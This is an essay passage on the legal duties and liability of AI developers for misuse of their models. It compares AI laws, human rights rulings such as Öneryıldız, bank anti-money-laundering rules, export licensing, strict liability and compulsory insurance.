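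The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability would help a company if an agent broke into its servers without being asked to. It might not help a fraud victim, because a model that writes a convincing fake email on request has done what its user intended.

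Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by some senators in late September to also make both the makers and the users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse. Criminal liability would need a stricter test than due diligence, since few people would want to imprison an engineer for a minor lapse.

The table compares the laws that already exist or have a date on which they take effect, together with the vetoed SB 1047.

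| Law | Whom it binds | Harm to foresee | Knowledge that triggers action | Prevention or disclosure | Open weights | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Reasonably foreseeable harm on a large scale | Developer must look for risks itself | Prevention: test, assess and mitigate | Covered | European Commission |
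| EU due diligence directive (from 2029) | Very large companies | Abuses in own operations and chain of activities | Harm it identified or should have identified | Prevention, but not of misuse by customers | People who download fall outside | National authorities |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need $500 million revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion damage, of listed types | Its own risk assessments; incidents | Disclosure, and following its own framework | Covered | State attorney general |
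| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers, much as in SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, much as in SB 53 | Its own risk assessments; incidents | Mainly disclosure | Covered | State attorney general, with a new oversight office |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Mass casualties or $500 million damage of listed types | Unreasonable risk, known or not | Prevention: reasonable care | Covered, including most altered versions | State attorney general |
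| US negligence law | Almost anyone | Foreseeable injury or property damage; other losses less often | Knew or should have known | Prevention: reasonable care | Little guidance from courts | Victims and states, in court |
| US product liability | Businesses that supply products | Harm from foreseeable use | Varies by state; sometimes none | Prevention: safe design and warnings | Unsettled | Victims and states, in court |
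| US FTC Act | Most businesses | Substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid | None formally, but ignoring known fraud counts against a company | Prevention of unfair practices, and honest claims | Unsettled | Federal Trade Commission |

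## Where the comparison with states fails

The argument for applying the human rights standard to developers is an analogy with states:

1. A state owes due diligence because it can influence private wrongdoers and foresee the harm they may do.
2. A developer has comparable influence over the people who use its model, and can also foresee the harm.
3. Influence and foresight create the duty, whether or not the duty-bearer is a sovereign state.
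4. A developer therefore owes due diligence too.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and developers can foresee the common kinds of misuse. But the second premise is only partly true, and the third is too broad.

### Does influence create a duty?

The Srebrenica case offers the best support for the third premise. Serbia did not govern the area, and the International Court of Justice found that it did not control the massacre. The judges still expected Serbia to do its best to prevent the massacre, because it had more influence over the Bosnian Serb army than any other party to the Genocide Convention.

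In the Bosnian Genocide case, Serbia had a duty to prevent genocide because it was a party to the Genocide Convention. Its influence over the Bosnian Serb army determined how much it had to do. A company that sold lorries to that army might also have had some influence, but the Convention gave it no duty of prevention. The case therefore shows that a state's existing duty can extend beyond the territory it governs, but the comparison with AI developers only works if influence alone can create a duty.

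The Global Compact, a voluntary UN programme, had asked companies to support human rights within their "sphere of influence". John Ruggie, who was preparing the UN Guiding Principles, objected in *Clarifying the Concepts of "Sphere of influence" and "Complicity"* (2008) that the phrase mixes impact with leverage. Impact is harm that arises from a company's own activities or relationships, while leverage is its influence over people who are causing harm or could prevent it. In his view, a company is responsible for its impact, but holding it responsible because of leverage alone would assume that "can implies ought". A large AI company might be able to persuade a government that wants its data centres to free a jailed journalist, but it does not wrong the journalist by failing to try.

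Ruggie also feared that if companies had to act wherever they had influence, a government could deliberately neglect its own duties and wait for public pressure to make a company take over.

Wood (2012), in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, agrees that leverage alone is not enough, but argues that it creates a responsibility to make an effort, though not to succeed, when four conditions are met. The company must have a morally significant connection to the wrongdoer or the victim, it must be able to make a difference, it must be able to do so at an acceptable cost to itself, and the threat to human rights must be serious enough.

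A closed voice-cloning service meets these conditions because it produces the fake voice, a cheap consent check would stop many frauds, and the victims may lose their savings. For an open-weight model, the conditions apply mainly to the decision to release it.

Most claims against developers do not depend on leverage. A model that writes a fraudster's emails contributes to the fraud, which is closer to what Ruggie calls impact. He warned against limiting responsibility to harms that a company controls or directly causes, because a company can also contribute to harm indirectly.

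The third premise would be more convincing if it said that a company owes care when it supplies the means of serious harm and can reduce the danger without unreasonable burden. That duty would not depend on the company resembling a state. Human rights cases would still help determine how much care a developer owes, but they would not be the basis for the duty.

### Powers a developer lacks

The police can search a person's home and arrest them, and a court can send them to prison. A developer can do none of this, and a user it bans can go to a competitor. Within its own service, however, a developer can check every request before answering and refuse it without a warrant or a trial, which is a power no police force has over ordinary life.

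A developer has a great deal of control over its closed model but very little over the person using it. The *Osman* test can accommodate this difference because it requires only steps within the authorities' powers. If a user is planning a murder, the developer may have to close his account and give the police what it knows, but it does not have to find him.

A developer also has no territory, and its users and their victims may live almost anywhere. States face a version of this problem too. Malaihollo and Lane describe a 2017 advisory opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted that a state can owe duties to people abroad if it controls the domestic activity that harms them. Their example is a company whose pollution crosses a border. They criticise the court for confusing control over the source of harm with jurisdiction over the victim. That criticism matters less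 for a developer, whose duty would not depend on having jurisdiction over anyone.

A more serious difference is that a developer has no authority over its competitors. A state can require every bank in the country to check its customers, but a developer that adds an identity check may lose customers to one that does not. Part of that loss counts against the safeguard, because innocent people who leave lose a service they preferred. The fees lost when fraudsters leave should not count, and a careless rival's practices should not set the standard here, just as they do not for marginal risk.

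Like developers, states cannot bind their competitors. Companies may move abroad if a government regulates AI strictly, but human rights courts do not treat this as a reason to leave people unprotected. Competition is a good reason for a state to set the same rules for all developers, but it is a weak excuse for a developer to do nothing while it waits for those rules.

Small developers lack a state's resources, which should reduce what the duty requires of them but not remove it. Wood draws on the philosopher Tom Sorell, who points out that a company's wealth is a poor measure of how dangerous its business is. A five-person company that sells an unfiltered voice-cloning tool may need to take more precautions than a large one that sells a spell checker. Sorell adds that a company that loses its money keeps its obligations, though it may be less able to meet them.

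### Private enforcement

A developer that closes an account is enforcing terms it wrote itself, whereas a state punishes people under laws that a legislature passed and courts apply. In a 2010 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Ruggie warned that if companies' responsibilities depended on their capacity, a large company in a poor country might take on more and more of the work of government without democratic legitimacy, and the state would have less incentive to develop its own capacity.

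This is a good objection to making developers act as a police force, but much of what due diligence requires of them is ordinary care with a product. A pharmacist who refuses to sell poison to a suspicious customer is not punishing the customer and does not need a mandate from voters. The same is true of a developer whose model declines to write a threatening letter.

The objection is stronger when a developer acts against a user than when it refuses a request. Closing an account could cost a freelance programmer her income if few other services are as good. She should be able to find out which rule she allegedly broke and ask a person to review the decision. A developer should not search her social media for evidence of a crime, because that is a job for the police.

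The lack of a mandate should also limit which uses a developer has to prevent. In a country that bans protest, a student who uses a chatbot to organise a march is breaking the law. A developer that tried to prevent every illegal use would help enforce the ban. Its duty of care should therefore concern harm to other people, even though its terms of use may forbid more.

The state also cannot hand over its own responsibilities. In *Costello-Roberts v. the United Kingdom* (1993), a case about corporal punishment in a private school cited by Malaihollo and Lane, the European Court of Human Rights said that a state cannot "absolve itself from responsibility by delegating its obligations" to private bodies. If a developer reports a credible plan for a shooting and the police ignore it, the developer's care does not excuse the police.

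### Who deserves the benefit of the doubt

The European Court of Human Rights gives states some freedom to choose how they protect people, which it calls a margin of appreciation. The justification is that national authorities know local conditions and are accountable to voters, who can remove a government that chooses badly. Some critics consider the doctrine unsuitable for the Americas because they regard the region's states as less democratic.

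The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has been more cautious about deferring to states. Malaihollo and Lane suggest that this may be because the court has heard many cases about forced disappearances, in which deference would have let almost every government escape blame.

A developer usually knows its model better than a judge does, but it is not democratically accountable. The people whom fraudsters phone did not elect its board, and it may earn money from the service whose safety it is judging. A court should therefore give weight to its engineers' views on whether a filter works, but defer much less to its managers on how many frauds are acceptable. Judges have one less reason to be lenient with a developer than with a state, which makes the developer's duty stricter in this respect.

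Victims cannot take a developer to a human rights court. This is mainly a problem of enforcement, but it also affects how clear the standard can become. Lawyers can apply the *Osman* test because judges have used it for nearly three decades in cases about gunmen, prisoners and violent husbands. Developers will have few comparable examples until national courts or regulators decide more cases about AI.

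### The rubbish tip at Ümraniye

The analogy also understates what developers owe. A state does not create its dangerous residents, such as Paul Paget-Lewis, the teacher who shot the Osmans, and it cannot choose to have none. A developer builds its model, often profits from it, usually knows it better than anyone else and can decide not to release it. It has more in common with a state that runs something dangerous itself, such as the rubbish tip where methane exploded in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004).

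The municipal rubbish tip at Ümraniye, in Istanbul, opened in the early 1970s. It did not meet technical standards and had no means of preventing an explosion. The city council opposed a recommendation from the prime minister's Environment Office to bring the tip up to standard. In August 1992 the council also opposed a local mayor's attempt to have a court close the site temporarily. An explosion there in April 1993 killed nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız, who had built a house without permission in the slum beside the tip.

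The European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. Once the authorities knew or should have known of the danger, they had to take whatever preventive measures were "necessary and sufficient" to protect people living nearby, especially because they had themselves set up the site and authorised its operation.

The judges said states must pay special attention to regulating dangerous activities. The rules must cover the licensing, setup, operation, security and supervision of these activities, and must require everyone involved to take practical steps to protect the public. They must also include procedures for finding faults in the process and mistakes by the people in charge. The public has a right to information about the danger.

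This was still a duty to take reasonable care. The judges accepted that they should not choose Istanbul's policies or impose an impossible burden. Turkey lost because it had not installed a gas-extraction system, a practical precaution that could have worked without taking an excessive share of the state's resources.

The judges said that warning the residents would not have been enough without practical measures to make the tip safer. By the same reasoning, a developer does not meet its duty just by publishing an honest report about how well its model can hack. Laws that mainly require disclosure, such as California's SB 53, therefore demand less of developers than this judgment would.

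The second point concerns rules that nobody enforces. The Turkish government blamed Öneryıldız for living there illegally, but officials had left the family undisturbed, charged them council tax and provided public services. The judges concluded that the government could not now blame the victims. A developer's ban on fraud should likewise count for little if it knows that a customer is breaking the ban and keeps taking the customer's money. (The comparison is imperfect because the people in Ümraniye were victims, while the fraudster is the wrongdoer.)

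Engineers knew how to make the rubbish tip safe, and Turkish regulations already required a drainage system that released the methane in a controlled way. No comparable device makes a model safe from every jailbreak, so a developer may take all the known precautions and still leave a serious danger. This matters more than the most obvious difference, which is that misuse requires a person who chooses to do harm, while methane can explode without one. A gun also needs someone to fire it, and in *Kotilainen* the European Court of Human Rights still imposed a special duty of diligence on the Finnish police.

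*Öneryıldız* is therefore a closer analogy than *Osman* for the release of an AI system that can break into well-defended networks or help to make a biological weapon. Its standard would be excessive for a model that only drafts letters, whose misuse is real but rarely threatens many lives. Because the danger comes from particular abilities, a developer should not have to meet that standard for every language model.

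The judgment also supports the argument that states must regulate AI companies because, according to the European Court of Human Rights' guide, the right to life can cover inherently dangerous activities, whether public or private.

In the Turkish case, two mayors received suspended fines worth about €10 for neglecting their duties. The judges found this inadequate. They said that if officials fully understood the likely consequences and still failed to act, the lack of a criminal prosecution could itself violate the right to life. It would be useful to make the same distinction for companies, with damages or a regulator's fine for ordinary carelessness, while a manager who knowingly leaves thousands of people in mortal danger may deserve a criminal trial.

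### Banks and their customers

Banks, like developers of closed models, provide a useful service to millions of people, a few of whom use it for crime. Governments set rules for how banks must guard against this, rather than relying on each bank to decide how much care is reasonable. American banks must verify their customers' identities, understand what kind of activity to expect from them, monitor transactions, and report suspicious ones to the Treasury's financial crime unit without telling the customer.

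Anti-money-laundering rules for banks address two weaknesses in the analogy with states. They give banks a mandate from the legislature, and they bind competitors too. The law also protects a bank from lawsuits by customers it reports, and similar protection would help a developer that is unsure whether to call the police. The penalties for breaking the rules can be severe. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion after failing for years to monitor most of its transactions.

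A bank has more reason to fear punishment for failing to report a suspicious transaction than for filing an unnecessary report, so it tends to report when in doubt. American financial firms send the government millions of reports a year. Banks have also closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer businesses whose fees did not seem worth the risk. A developer under the same pressure might report thousands of chemistry students or stop serving security researchers.

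Conversations are also harder to judge than payments. A bank can check a transfer's amount, sender and recipient, but a developer may be unable to tell whether a description of a murder comes from a novelist. A bank also needs to know whose money it holds, whereas a developer can offer homework help without knowing who the pupil is. Bank-style checks therefore make most sense for customers who want access to unusually dangerous models, such as one that finds and exploits security flaws with few restrictions.

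Once anyone can freely download an open-weight model, its developer has no customers to check, but someone who runs a large model often has to rent computers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. A rule like this could help investigators find an intruder who ran an open model on rented machines, but not one who owned the hardware.

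### Licences for dangerous goods

Export controls leave the most difficult decisions to the government. They cover dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. A corrosion-resistant pump, for example, might go to a fertiliser factory or a chemical weapons plant. Whether the seller needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use.

The seller still has to be careful. American guidance lists warning signs, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated equipment it has no apparent use for. It also tells exporters not to "self-blind", or shut out information that might reveal a problem. This instruction resembles the rule on wilful blindness.

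A licence suits a decision that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. An official could examine the tests beforehand, ask for better ones or refuse permission, and a careful developer would not have to worry that its rivals could skip the process. The official would also act under a public mandate, which a company's safety team does not have.

Export licensing officials usually ask who the buyer is and where the product is going, but these questions have no useful answer when anyone can download a model's weights. To control such releases, the government would have to license publication, which would give it considerable power over research and speech. Existing American export rules exempt published software and were not designed to protect people from crimes at home. A licence also cannot replace care by the developer, because the official depends on what the developer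 discloses and may not learn about a new jailbreak until after the release.

### Paying even after taking care

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. American law applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and can create large risks even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger as examples, and argues that courts should treat the development of the most advanced AI systems the same way.

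A company can be strictly liable even when someone else's crime caused the harm. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves stole explosives from a storage site near Anchorage, Alaska, then blew up the rest to hide the theft. The explosion damaged buildings more than two miles away. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the companies in charge of the site were strictly liable, because it was not extraordinary for thieves to destroy evidence. A court could reason similarly if a criminal used a developer's model to attack a power grid, but it would first have to decide that the model was abnormally dangerous.

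The main argument for strict liability is that a negligence rule leaves some harm uncompensated, as in the earlier example of a filter that cost $5 million a year and cut the expected harm from $10 million to $4 million. The table assumes that the developer can pay any damages.

| Millions of dollars a year | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the filter | 0 | 5 |
| Expected harm | 10 | 4 |
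| Developer's expected cost under negligence | 10 | 5 |
| Developer's expected cost under strict liability | 10 | 9 |
| Victims' expected uncompensated loss under negligence | 0 | 4 |

Under either rule, the developer saves money by installing the filter. Without it, the developer would pay for every attack, because the filter would more likely than not have stopped each one. But under negligence, a developer that installs the filter pays nothing for the attacks that still get through, and the victims bear those losses.

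Strict liability also affects whether a developer offers the service at all. Weil gives the example of someone who runs over a pedestrian in a large car. Under negligence law, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but usually not whether the trip was worth making in such a vehicle. Suppose the service in the table earns $8 million a year before these costs. With the filter, it makes a profit of $3 million under negligence but an expected loss of $1 million under strict liability, so strict liability would push the developer to withdraw it, improve it or charge more.

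Weil probably understates the reach of negligence by suggesting that developers are liable only if they omit well-established precautions. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, courts can require more precautions than an industry usually takes. But Weil is right that even the best current methods may leave a serious danger, and a negligence claim fails if the developer could not reasonably have done more.

The weakness of strict liability is that a developer pays for all the harm from its model but receives only part of the benefit. If the users in the example pay $8 million for a service that is worth $12 million to them, keeping the service gains the public $3 million a year after subtracting the cost of the filter and the harm from the remaining attacks. The developer would still lose money unless it could raise the price.

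### Who can insure a catastrophe?

Strict liability does little to deter a company that cannot pay, and a major attack could cost more than a developer and its insurer could pay together. Weil proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses, after smaller incidents that could easily have become much worse. The more such incidents occur for each catastrophe, the larger the disaster these damages can make a developer take into account. With 1,000 incidents per catastrophe, the limit is 1,000 times the insurable amount, and with ten it is only ten times that amount.

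Basing a developer's liability on the harm that misuse could have caused would be difficult. Suppose a man uses a chatbot to help him grow a dangerous bacterium but infects only two people. The court would have to estimate how many he might have infected and how likely that was, with little data on either. It might overestimate the risk and order the developer to pay an enormous sum.

Insurance could help victims get paid, but a developer that knows its insurer will pay may become less careful, which economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers can do enough to outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect a company, charge it more if it takes risks, make it pay part of each loss or refuse to cover it. They can also pay for safety research that helps all their customers.

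Trout doubts that the market will produce this result for advanced AI by itself, and proposes compulsory insurance that covers catastrophes but not routine losses. Ideally, the few leading developers would jointly own a single specialised insurer that covers them all. The rules would forbid a developer from meeting the requirement through its own insurer that covers nobody else. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research but could benefit from more demand for such cover.

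A shared insurer would have a strong reason to look for weak safeguards, since all its members would share the cost of a disaster caused by any one of them. But if the law required cover and the insurer could refuse it, the insurer could decide which models reached the public. That would bring back the problem of private power without a public mandate, so a regulator would have to supervise the insurer. The insurer would also have to price cover for attacks that have never happened.

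Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers pooled compensation, whose precedents include schemes for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries. For nuclear accidents, the state may have to pay when losses exceed what private insurers can cover. Tran questions whether taxpayers should do the same for AI companies, because the public benefit is less clear than for vaccines.

A fund that developers paid into would avoid part of this objection and could help victims who cannot discover which model a criminal used. But if every developer paid the same amount, the fund would not reward the careful ones. Contributions would have to reflect the danger of each model and the quality of its safeguards, so someone would still have to judge whether a developer had taken enough care.

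### The price of open release

Strict liability would be particularly hard on developers of open-weight models, who would remain liable, perhaps for years, for misuse they could no longer do much to reduce. An insurer could not monitor how people used copies of the models either.

Open-weight developers also receive a smaller share of the benefits. Suppose a free model brings hospitals and researchers $50 million a year in benefits and causes $4 million a year in expected harm. The public is much better off with the model, but a developer that charges nothing for it and is liable for the harm would expect to lose $4 million a year by publishing it. Weil responds to the fear of lost innovation by arguing that customers can pay higher prices, which does not help when the product is free.

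Strict liability would rightly discourage the release of a model with an expected harm of $500 million a year, but it would also discourage the release of a beneficial one. It could also fail to cover some indirect dangers. Weil points out that publishing an advanced model may help rivals catch up and lead other companies to rush out unsafe products, but a victim of one of those products could not plausibly sue the company that published the first model.

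A legislature could avoid most of these problems by limiting strict liability to deaths and major damage that result from a few exceptionally dangerous abilities. A student who published a small translation model would then owe only reasonable care. But if a company published a model that could break into well-defended networks by itself, and an intruder used it to cause a blackout, the company would have to pay for the blackout however thoroughly it had tested the model.
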